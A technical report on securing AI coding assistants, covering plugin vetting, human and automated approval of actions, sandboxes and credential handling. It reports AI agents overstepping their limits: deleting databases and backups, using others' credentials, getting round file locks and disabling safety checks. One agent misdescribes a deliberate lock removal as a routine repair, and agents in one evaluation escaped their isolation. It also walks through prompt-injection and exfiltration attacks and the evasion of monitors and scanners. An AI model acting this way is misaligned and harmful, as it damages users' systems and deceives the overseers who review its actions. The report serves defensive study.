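| Pinned version, verified on arrival | The files are the ones that reviewers saw | Whether the reviewers missed something |
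| Signature | Someone with the publisher's signing key released these files | Whether the publisher is honest and has kept the key safe |
| Locked settings | A project cannot loosen the organisation's rules | Whether the rules are adequate and the harness enforces them |

The other checks depend on an **inventory** of installed add-ons, although the inventory itself blocks nothing. JetBrains, which makes code editors, published a security notice naming at least 14 AI plugins from its marketplace and advised developers to search their code for exposed AI provider tokens. A company without a list of its installed plugins cannot tell which of its developers need to act. The inventory should cover each developer's personal settings as well as the repositories, because many add-ons appear only in personal settings.

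An approved list should identify each server by its address or the command that starts it, because a hostile project can give its own server the same name as a familiar one. Approving servers by publisher also has limits. OX Security could identify who owned the source for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages.

Pinning guarantees that a plugin's files stay the same, even if the plugin is malicious. OX Security found that 82% of MCP servers, apparently counting only those it had flagged, were malicious in the first version it saw. Pinning would not have helped there because there was no earlier clean version to pin. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone reviews the new version, so a team that falls behind on reviews will keep running code with old flaws. Some plugins, such as those Red Hat describes, have no pin or content hash, so anyone who reinstalls one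 gets whatever the repository contains at that moment.

A **signature** is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given set of files, and that anyone can verify. It would help if an attacker took over a publisher's repository without getting the private key, but it would not help against an author who was dishonest from the start. Skills mostly lack this protection. Daniel Vaughan (2026), reviewing Codex's plugin system, points out that assistants load skill files as plain instructions, without the signature checks that conventional software packages can have.

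**Locked settings** let an administrator set rules that override the developer's and the project's. In Claude Code, an organisation's managed settings can restrict which servers and plugins its staff may use, or stop anyone from turning off permission prompts. The developer's account must not be able to edit the file that holds these rules, because the assistant normally runs with that account's privileges and could otherwise change the rules.

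A locked rule also works only if the harness enforces it. ClawdBytes reports that Claude Code stopped applying its rules against forbidden commands when a command was very long, a bug Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.90. A company should therefore test that its locked rules work, and retest them after updates.

### Services that change after approval

Pins and signatures work for files that the developer's machine can inspect. A developer using a remote MCP server sees only its address, tool descriptions and replies, so approval at installation shows only that it seemed acceptable that day. OX Security found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled, where outsiders could not verify the code.

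A harness could save the tool descriptions at approval and ask for approval again if they change. This would catch new instructions hidden in a description, but not a server that kept its description and started copying the data it received.

A skill stored on the developer's disk has the same weakness if it sends the assistant to a web page. In June 2026 AIR published a skill that contained no setup instructions of its own and linked to a page AIR controlled. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into the skills.sh marketplace. The page held genuine documentation at the time. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script, which only reported the user's email address to the company. AIR says it reached more than 26,000 agents this way.

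The skill's own files never changed, so a verified pin would have matched throughout. In Snyk's survey, 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetched outside content. Many need to because their purpose is to look things up, so banning this would block useful skills along with dangerous ones. A company can instead require a skill to include its setup instructions, which reviewers can read and pin.

Attackers can also adjust a skill until it passes security scans. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes how the security company Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and three scanners built into marketplaces. Trail of Bits concluded that a scanner examines one fixed package, while an attacker can keep changing it and trying again.

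For remote services, Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises users to treat all others as untrusted. It recommends trying an unfamiliar service on fake data first, in an environment where a malicious tool can do little harm. This trial can reveal a service that misbehaves from the start, but a malicious operator can wait for real data.

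## Approving actions as they happen: people and automated reviewers

A configuration check can't stop a well-configured assistant from deleting the wrong database, because the model chooses its actions only after it starts working. The harness can hold a proposed action until a person or an automated reviewer approves it. Vendors first relied on developers to approve actions and have since moved much of that work to automated reviewers. There is good evidence that people review actions poorly. How well automated reviewers perform depends on which actions reach them and how clearly the developer's request covers those actions.

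### Harm without an attacker

Much of the harm that approval is meant to prevent comes from assistants trying to help. Anthropic gives several examples adapted from its incident log. A user asked Claude to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster, and Claude tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have been a colleague's. In another case, Claude hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other keys that might work. In a third, a deployment failed its safety check, so Claude tried again with the check turned off.

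Other companies' models do similar things. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cites an OpenAI disclosure about GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had asked the model only to keep a job running. When the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases that became public because the damage was severe. In July 2025 an agent made by the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in a live database. In 2026 a Cursor agent running a Claude model erased the production database of the company PocketOS. The company says the deletion took nine seconds and ran without a confirmation prompt. The agent also erased the backups, because they were on the same storage volume.

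Qu and colleagues also measured how often assistants overstep on harmless tasks, running 500 scenarios on four products with approval checks turned off. In one scenario, a user asked for a folder to be tidied, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything in it: two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of the project's production passwords.

Claude Code overstepped more often when the request didn't state what it was allowed to touch, but the size of the effect varied. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios that the researchers picked by hand, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the request included that statement. When the researchers removed the statement and changed nothing else, it overstepped in 13 scenarios (17.1%). With Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. In the main set, where the researchers also varied other features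 of the task, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

The choice of product made an even larger difference. In the main set, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios inside Claude Code but 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source assistant that stops to ask before it continues. OpenHands completed about as many tasks, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. The true rates of overstepping are probably somewhat lower, because about a quarter of the recorded violations in a hand-checked sample were scoring errors.

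In November 2026, Lim and Neo tested whether newer models, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, would overstep in a setting that looked real. They cut 100 real coding sessions off partway through and had another model play the user and supply the results of commands from there on. Depending on the model, the assistant used a colleague's login in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. In 6 to 31, it changed files when the user had only asked a question, although some of those edits touched only comments or documentation. When a file it needed was locked against changes, it got around the lock in 87 to 94.

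A locked file can look like a fault that needs fixing, so the researchers repeated that test after adding a rule against editing or unlocking locked files to the project's rules file. Two of the models then stopped doing so completely. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions, and in one of them it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it. Writing limits down takes little effort and is worth doing, but a team can't rely on every model to follow them.

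In one of these sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra identified the file's lock as deliberate but removed it anyway, describing each step as a routine repair. A developer who glanced at those messages would have thought the assistant was just fixing a file, which is a problem for any system that depends on people reading what the assistant proposes.

Rashidi found that none of the access-control papers in that survey addressed unrequested actions of this kind. Such actions are hard to write rules against because the same command can be right in one task and unauthorised in another.

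### Why people approve almost everything

An approval prompt shows the proposed action and waits for the developer to allow or refuse it. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, a developer who has to answer a prompt for every file write and shell command can't start a long task and walk away.

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts in data Anthropic published in March 2026, and 97% in data it published in August. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly careful person would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rates don't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they do read some requests, though people reject plans for many reasons besides safety.

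The ways users avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. Many of the rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had done the same.

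Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the test software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

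| | Reviewer stopped it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but testers who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, which could account for part of the decline. The automated reviewer's rate stayed level throughout.

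The gap is too large to dismiss, although the conditions favoured the automated reviewer. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and someone guarding their own company's database would presumably pay more attention. The dangerous commands were also obvious and hadn't arisen from the task. A reviewer that compares each action with the user's request should catch those more easily than a plausible step that goes slightly too far. Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default.

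Anthropic's data from real use points the same way but is harder to interpret. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because flagged sessions aren't typical, these percentages don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

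### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's current documentation and its account of the March design, an action in auto mode passes through these steps:

1. The harness applies the user's fixed rules. A forbidden command stops here, and a command on the "ask" list prompts the user. Commands the user has specifically allowed usually run at once, but the harness ignores rules so broad that they would let any program run.
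2. The harness lets through actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, except for certain protected files. It asks the user about the first read outside the project.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and network requests. The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards refusal. If it has no objection, the action runs.
4. If it objects, it considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

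In the failing-test example, the assistant could read the test file and edit the source file without review. The reviewer would check the command to run the tests, unless the developer had already allowed it.

The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's rules file and the assistant's requests for actions other than simple reads. The harness removes the assistant's own explanations so that they can't sway the reviewer toward a bad decision. It also removes tool output, where planted instructions usually arrive. As a result, the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If the assistant asks to delete a job by number, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the number came from a search of the cluster or the model made it up. A separate scan looks for planted instructions in tool output and adds a warning for the assistant if it finds any.

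Much of the reviewer's work is deciding what the user has authorised. Anthropic divides its blocking rules into those that nothing the user writes can lift, such as the rule against sending private data outside, and those that a specific request can lift. A request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise the assistant to overwrite a shared branch's history; the user has to ask for that specifically. A user can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation, so, unlike fixed rules in the settings, they can be lost when the harness shortens a long session.

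After a refusal, the assistant receives a reason. The user can open a list of blocked actions and let the assistant retry one. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to prompting the user for approval.

When an unattended run has no person to ask about a blocked action, the harness in Anthropic's March design ended the process. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the assistant keeps working. Continuing is more convenient for long jobs, but it gives an assistant that keeps proposing harmful actions more chances to find one the reviewer will allow.

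### How Codex's Auto-review decides

OpenAI's reviewer starts from a different place. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer considers only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly those that cross the sandbox's boundary. The sequence is:

1. The assistant works inside the sandbox, where permitted actions run without review.
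2. It asks to do something the sandbox doesn't permit, such as contacting an outside server or editing a file elsewhere on the disk.
3. The harness sends the request to a separate Codex agent, whose only job is to decide whether the action should run. This agent can look up missing context without changing anything, though it rarely does.
4. The reviewing agent approves or refuses the action and gives a reason.

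After a refusal, the harness tells the assistant not to pursue the same result by another route. The assistant has to find a substantially safer method or stop and ask. The user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry again and may still refuse it.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions that skip review** | Reads, edits to most project files, and commands the user has specifically allowed | Anything the sandbox and the user's rules already permit |
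| **What the reviewer sees** | The user's messages, the rules file and most requested actions | The user's messages, the assistant's visible messages, and relevant actions with their outputs |
| **After repeated refusals** | Three in a row or 20 in a session: the harness prompts the user | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews: the harness stops the current turn |

The second row reflects a disagreement about design. Codex's reviewer can use a tool's output to check whether the assistant has chosen the right target, but it also receives any text planted in that output. When Anthropic gave its reviewer the assistant's messages and the tool outputs, the reviewer got worse at catching unrequested actions. OpenAI hasn't published the same comparison for its reviewer, and the choice that suits one model may not suit the other.

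### What the error rates mean in practice

Anthropic's March figures measure auto mode on three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary ones by its own staff, 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | False alarms on ordinary actions | Missed, real oversteps | Missed, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quick answer only** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
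| **Quick answer, then reasoning** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes most of the false alarms but also clears some harmful actions that the quick answer had flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed change, as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

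The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure and the least certain. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. It excludes harm that nobody noticed, which a reviewer may also find harder to notice.

To see what the rates mean together, suppose an assistant proposes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. The 10 is an assumption, since nobody has published a reliable figure.

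- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.4% ≈ 40
- Harmful actions caught: 10 × 83% ≈ 8
- Harmful actions missed: 10 × 17% ≈ 2

The reviewer refuses about 48 actions, and only about one refusal in six is justified. If one of the 10,000 actions were harmful, about 2% of refusals would be justified, and if 100 were harmful, about 68% would be. Teams can therefore disagree about how useful a reviewer is, even when its error rates are the same for all of them, because harmful actions are more common in some teams' work.

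The example also shows why the second stage is useful. The quick answer alone would catch about nine of the 10 harmful actions but would raise about 850 false alarms. Adding the second stage avoids about 800 of those false alarms but misses roughly one more harmful action. Most of the 40 remaining false alarms lead only to a retry, because the assistant usually finds another way. The two missed actions matter more, since either could be the one that deletes the database.

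OpenAI's published example also covers 10,000 actions, all inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. OpenAI calls this snapshot illustrative. It measures convenience more than safety, since it doesn't include how many of the seven refusals were right or how many of the 713 approvals were wrong.

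To test its reviewer's safety, OpenAI used mostly artificial cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of cases where the assistant overstepped and 99.3% of prompt injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The latter figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included deletion and data tampering, although the company considers most of the additional misses too minor to block.

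OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate for overstepping isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because the first comes from constructed cases, which tend to be clearer than the real sessions behind the second. The reviewers also check different actions, since Codex's reviewer never checks what happens inside the sandbox.

Anthropic has changed auto mode since March. Claude Sonnet 5 has replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the default reviewer. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the harness now checks for such work and gives the reviewer the result. The reviewer is also given information on whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation working with Anthropic, attacked the reviewer before and after some of these changes, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.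 These were artificial attacks designed to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not an update to the earlier 17% figure.

### Vague requests and hidden effects

Outside researchers found much higher miss rates by choosing harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose exact target or acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

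Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the reviewer, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the assistant couldn't find the expected command for a job, it often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Of the actions the reviewer did examine, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones.

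Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, while Anthropic's cases came from everyday work. The study dates from April, before the later changes. But people do write vague requests, and the result suggests that the reviewer works better when a developer names the exact branch, folder or database.

A clear approval request doesn't help if the command doesn't show what it will do. The command to run a stranger's test suite may be two harmless-looking words that start a program that deletes files. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project defines the command for itself. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell which of these it will do.

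The tests of auto mode used two sets of tasks, with models from other companies as both the assistant and the reviewer, so the results concern auto mode's design more than Anthropic's models. On 682 ordinary development tasks with a risk built in, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% for the same assistant model in a simpler harness with no approval. On 102 tasks where the harm was inside a tool the user had asked for, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 71.6% in the simpler harness. In one case the user asked for a routine database update, and auto mode allowed a command that also deleted three tables.

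Wu and colleagues propose running the command first and deciding afterwards. Their system, Caper, works like this:

1. It saves a copy of the assistant's working environment, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command and records which files changed, which secrets the program read and which servers it tried to contact.
3. It gives a short report of these effects to a reviewing model, along with the user's request.
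4. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay and the assistant receives the command's output. If not, the system restores the saved copy and tells the assistant why.

When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer and the models stayed the same, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the ordinary tasks. Caper's standalone version refused only 1.0% of harmless tasks that used the same commands. Without the report of effects, the same reviewing model had to guess the effects and refused 61.8% of those tasks.

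This is strong evidence that a reviewer needs to know what a command does, although the researchers designed both the system and the hidden-tool test. Caper can restore files but can't take back a message once it's sent, so the trial run has to happen without network access. A hostile program could also detect the trial and do nothing harmful until it ended, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who tried this.

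### Tests with planted instructions

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products on prompt injection. The firm tested the versions available on 17 July 2026 in 72 scenarios that it withheld from Anthropic, running each one 10 times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

| Product and model | With automated reviewer | With no approval checks |
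|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so the test provides very little evidence of what auto mode adds. Many more attacks would have succeeded against Codex without its reviewer, which stopped about two thirds of them. The comparison therefore favours Claude Code as a whole product, but it doesn't establish that its reviewer is better.

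The test had other limits. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. According to Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the result. The 720 attempts, none of which succeeded, also repeated only 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 independent trials would be. If each scenario counts as one trial, the data are still consistent with success in about 4% of new scenarios.

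In August 2026 an outside security researcher, Johann Rehberger, got past auto mode. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, describes Rehberger's attacks on Claude Code with Opus 5, which succeeded in three or four of five runs. Those samples are far too small to give a general rate, but they show that the zero doesn't hold for every attack.

### When a person should still decide

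Both companies acknowledge that their automated reviewers have limits. Anthropic writes that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI warns that its testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused. It adds that Auto-review is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

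A team can require a person to approve a few actions and leave the rest to the automated reviewer. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule makes the tool request a person's approval before it runs a chosen command, such as one that uploads code, even in auto mode. These rules match the way a command begins, so they can miss the same command written differently. A hook that inspects the full command is more thorough. For actions that should never happen, Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule, which no later approval can override.

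Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make people read them. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before fatigue could have built up. A prompt for a high-stakes action would probably work better if it described the command's effect, such as deleting three tables from the live database, instead of showing only the command. The harness would have to determine that effect itself, because an assistant that has misjudged an action will also describe it wrongly.

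## Sandboxes, network limits and access to credentials

Approval protects a database only if the reviewer recognises that a command will delete it. Confinement limits what a command can reach, so it can protect the database even when everyone has misjudged the command. If the assistant has no route to the database, the command fails, whether it came from a planted instruction, a mistake, a deceived user or the assistant doing more than it was asked.

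*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted, the way an operating system treats any program, and giving it only the access its task needs. Every request that could affect something valuable should go through a check that runs outside the model and that the model can't bypass. A sandbox alone isn't enough because it controls which data the assistant can access, but not what the assistant does with that data.

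A list of forbidden commands is simpler to set up than a sandbox but much easier to get around. Rashidi describes a test in which a language model looked for ways past 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass. A command that deletes a file can be written in many ways, but every version has to go through the operating system, where a sandbox can block the deletion.

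### Operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

The lightest boundary is a sandbox that the operating system enforces around each command. Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt on macOS, which comes with the system. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, a small program that gives a command a restricted view of the machine. The command still uses the developer's installed tools and shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files and devices.

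A container has its own files and can access outside folders only if someone mounts them, meaning makes them available inside it. But it shares the host's kernel, and a flaw in the kernel or in the software that starts containers can let code escape. Rashidi gives the example of Leaky Vessels, a flaw in the container software runc that let a specially made container reach the host's files. The runc developers have since fixed it.

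A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the software running the virtual machine to reach the host.

| Boundary | What it shares with the host | Cost | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, the installed tools and, by default, most readable files | Very little delay | Works in the existing project, but some tools fail |
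| Container | The kernel and any mounted folders | Start-up time, and an environment to maintain | Can hold the whole assistant, but needs its own copy of every tool |
| Virtual machine | Any mounted folders | A full boot, and more memory | Gives the strongest separation, but is harder to connect to local tools |

The right sandbox depends on the work. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that OpenAI rejected Microsoft's disposable virtual machine because Codex has to work on the developer's actual project with the developer's own tools, and because home editions of Windows don't include the feature. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its assistant for general office work, because many of its users can't judge whether a shell command is safe.

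Containers are awkward sandboxes for projects that build containers. Docker, which makes container software, explains that running containers inside a container requires a privileged mode that greatly weakens the isolation. Its product for coding assistants instead uses a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

Windows had no ready equivalent of Seatbelt that suited Codex, so OpenAI built one. The first version tried to block network access by changing settings that most programs check before connecting. Any program could ignore those settings, including a harmless one that made its own connections. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account that the system's firewall blocks from the network, and programs can't opt out of the block.

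### One command inside a sandbox

Suppose the developer in the failing-test example has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, and one of the stranger's tests contains code that tries to steal a login key. According to Anthropic's documentation, the command to run the tests would meet these checks:

1. **Launch.** The harness starts the tests inside the sandbox. Any program the tests start has the same limits.
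2. **File writes.** The tests save their results in the project folder, which the operating system permits. When one of them tries to change the developer's terminal start-up file, the operating system refuses because the file is outside the project. It would also refuse a change to the project's Claude Code settings, since a new hook there could later run outside the sandbox.
3. **File reads.** The malicious test opens the login key in the developer's home folder. This succeeds unless the developer has blocked that folder.
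4. **Network.** The test tries to send the key to an outside server. It has no direct connection to the internet, only to a proxy, an intermediary program outside the sandbox that compares the server's name with a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty. In manual mode, the developer has to decide whether to allow the connection. In auto mode, the assistant has to name the servers a command needs so that the reviewer can check them with the command, and the proxy refuses any other server.
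5. **Result.** The connection fails and the model sees the error. It may ask to run the command again outside the sandbox, which normally needs approval from the developer or the automated reviewer.

The fifth step leaves a gap if the developer has already written a rule that lets the test command run without approval. The same rule also allows the retry outside the sandbox, where the malicious test can send the key. The developer can prevent this by turning off such retries.

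A sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. The test could send the key out immediately if its network access were unrestricted. Limiting only the network would not be enough, because the test could still alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

Even with both limits, the tests can change the project's own code, because the assistant needs write access to it. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that other tools or people may later run altered scripts and build steps outside the sandbox. Someone still has to review the changes before running the code elsewhere.

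### What commands can read and write by default

| Product | Sandbox on by default? | Where commands can write | What they can read | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | The project and a temporary folder | Nearly the whole computer | No domains allowed in advance |
| Codex | Yes | The project and temporary folders | Almost anything the user can read | Off |
| Cursor | Yes | The project and temporary folders | The whole system, including the folder for login keys | Off |
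| Zed | Yes | The project, except its Git data | Most of the disk | Off |

The limits in the Claude Code row apply only after the developer turns on the sandbox. Until then, approval is the main protection, and approved commands run with the developer's full access. The Codex defaults come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Wiesen, and the Cursor defaults come from Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* and *Terminal*. Zed also blocks writes to Git data, where a command could plant a hook that runs outside the sandbox.

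All four products limit writes far more tightly than reads, partly because ordinary commands need files from across the system. These defaults protect well against damage outside the project, but they rely on the network limit to keep secrets on the machine. Anthropic notes that a sandbox also doesn't change what the harness sends to the model provider, which includes any secrets in files the assistant reads.

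Developers can limit which files an assistant can read, but they usually have to set this up themselves. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so the developer has to name each file or folder. Cursor has an optional setting that limits commands mostly to the project. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* reported in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on a computer, whatever the settings. OpenAI now documents rules that block reads, but labels the feature as beta. Developers should test such a rule with a harmless file before relying on it.

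Most of these sandboxes cover only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside its sandbox, so blocking commands from reading a key doesn't stop the file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. On 30 October, Anthropic (2026) added a setting that stops the built-in editing tools from writing outside the working folders. Zed's sandbox covers only its terminal and web-fetching tool. A developer can put everything behind one boundary by running the whole assistant in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic considers the command sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended work.

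The sandbox may also be off when the developer thinks it is on. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, and it always does so on Windows outside the Linux subsystem. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start instead. Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen limits.

A repository's settings can also weaken the sandbox. Cursor merges the repository's sandbox file with the user's, so the repository can add writable folders or allowed domains unless a company policy overrides it. A repository's Claude Code settings can exempt certain commands from the sandbox unless an administrator has required sandboxing. These settings need the same review as hooks.

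Finally, the lists of protected files have gaps. Claude Code and Codex prevent commands from changing several of their own configuration folders, but neither company's published list includes the rules file in the project's main folder. So a package like the one NVIDIA tested could probably still write an AGENTS.md file from inside the Codex sandbox.

### What the 84% fall in prompts measures

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reported that sandboxing had reduced approval prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The harness could run many commands without approval because the sandbox limited what those commands could do.

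This figure measures how much the sandbox reduces interruptions, not how many attacks it stops. A badly designed sandbox could remove just as many prompts. Anthropic describes the reduction as safe, but showing that requires examining the boundary's design and trying to break it. To measure protection, researchers would need to run the same attacks with and without the sandbox and compare the harm. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs and permission systems on a shared benchmark.

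Fewer prompts could improve security indirectly if people read the remaining ones more carefully. But in Anthropic's later experiment, testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so there is little reason to expect a large effect. Turning on the sandbox would probably also prevent fewer prompts today, because auto mode already removes most of them.

### How data left through an approved address

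Claude Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved domains. One of them was Anthropic's own service, api.anthropic.com, because the product can't work without it. An outside report to Anthropic showed that data could leave by that route:

1. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the folder.
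3. It uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy checked the destination, found it on the approved list and let the upload through. The files arrived in the attacker's account.

Every part of the sandbox worked as designed. The proxy checked only the address, which was approved, and not the account, which belonged to the attacker.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects requests to its service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session, so it rejects requests that use another account's key. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

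Approving a domain approves everything a program can do there, including actions under someone else's account. A developer may allow github.com so that the assistant can download code, but the site also accepts uploads and public comments. Anthropic warns that broad domains like this one can be used to exfiltrate data. OpenAI notes that a domain rule doesn't establish that the destination is trustworthy.

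Claude Code's standard proxy checks the server name that a program supplies but does not decrypt the connection, so a program may be able to give an approved name and reach a different server. A company can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic, but it then has to maintain a system that can read everything the assistant sends.

Anthropic's repair worked because the company controls both the service and the session tokens. A team can't do the same for a public package registry, but it can direct the assistant to an internal copy that allows only downloads. Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code also limits what requests can do. Its Git proxy checks an upload's target repository and branch before adding the real login token.

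Codex users who turn on network access to install one package can also unintentionally let commands reach any address if they don't set domain rules. Access to local addresses is risky too, because some programs on a developer's machine accept local connections without a password, and a sandboxed command might get one of them to act outside the sandbox. Claude Code and Cursor block most local addresses by default.

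### Flaws in the boundary itself

Anthropic reports that standard isolation software has held up across its products, but the proxy it wrote itself failed. Widely used components have been attacked and repaired for years, while a new one may have been tested only by its authors. Coding assistants contain a lot of new code that enforces security boundaries. Rashidi reports that entrants at the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking contest demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, under rules that excluded unsafe modes and model manipulation that crossed no security boundary.

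Models can also find weaknesses in a boundary. Rashidi cites a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited known kinds of container flaws, including configuration mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which agents in an OpenAI evaluation, running with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure. They compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A sandbox therefore needs updates and testing like any other security software, and services it shares with other systems need their own protection.

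### Credentials outside the sandbox

A command can receive access keys even when it opens no credential files. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* notes that sandboxed commands inherit environment variables by default. These are values that the system passes to each program, and they often include access keys. A developer can remove chosen variables before each command runs, so the command can't leak keys from them.

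Claude Code can also mask a key that a command needs. The command receives a meaningless placeholder and puts it in its request. The proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key if the request is going to an approved destination. If the command prints its key to a log, only the placeholder appears there. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, a feature Anthropic still calls experimental. The developer should also name the servers that may receive the key, because otherwise the proxy will supply it to every allowed domain.

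Masking prevents theft but not misuse. An assistant with a masked database key can still delete the database if the key allows it, so the key needs narrow rights. A team can give an assistant much more freedom if it can only read a live database than if it can also change it.

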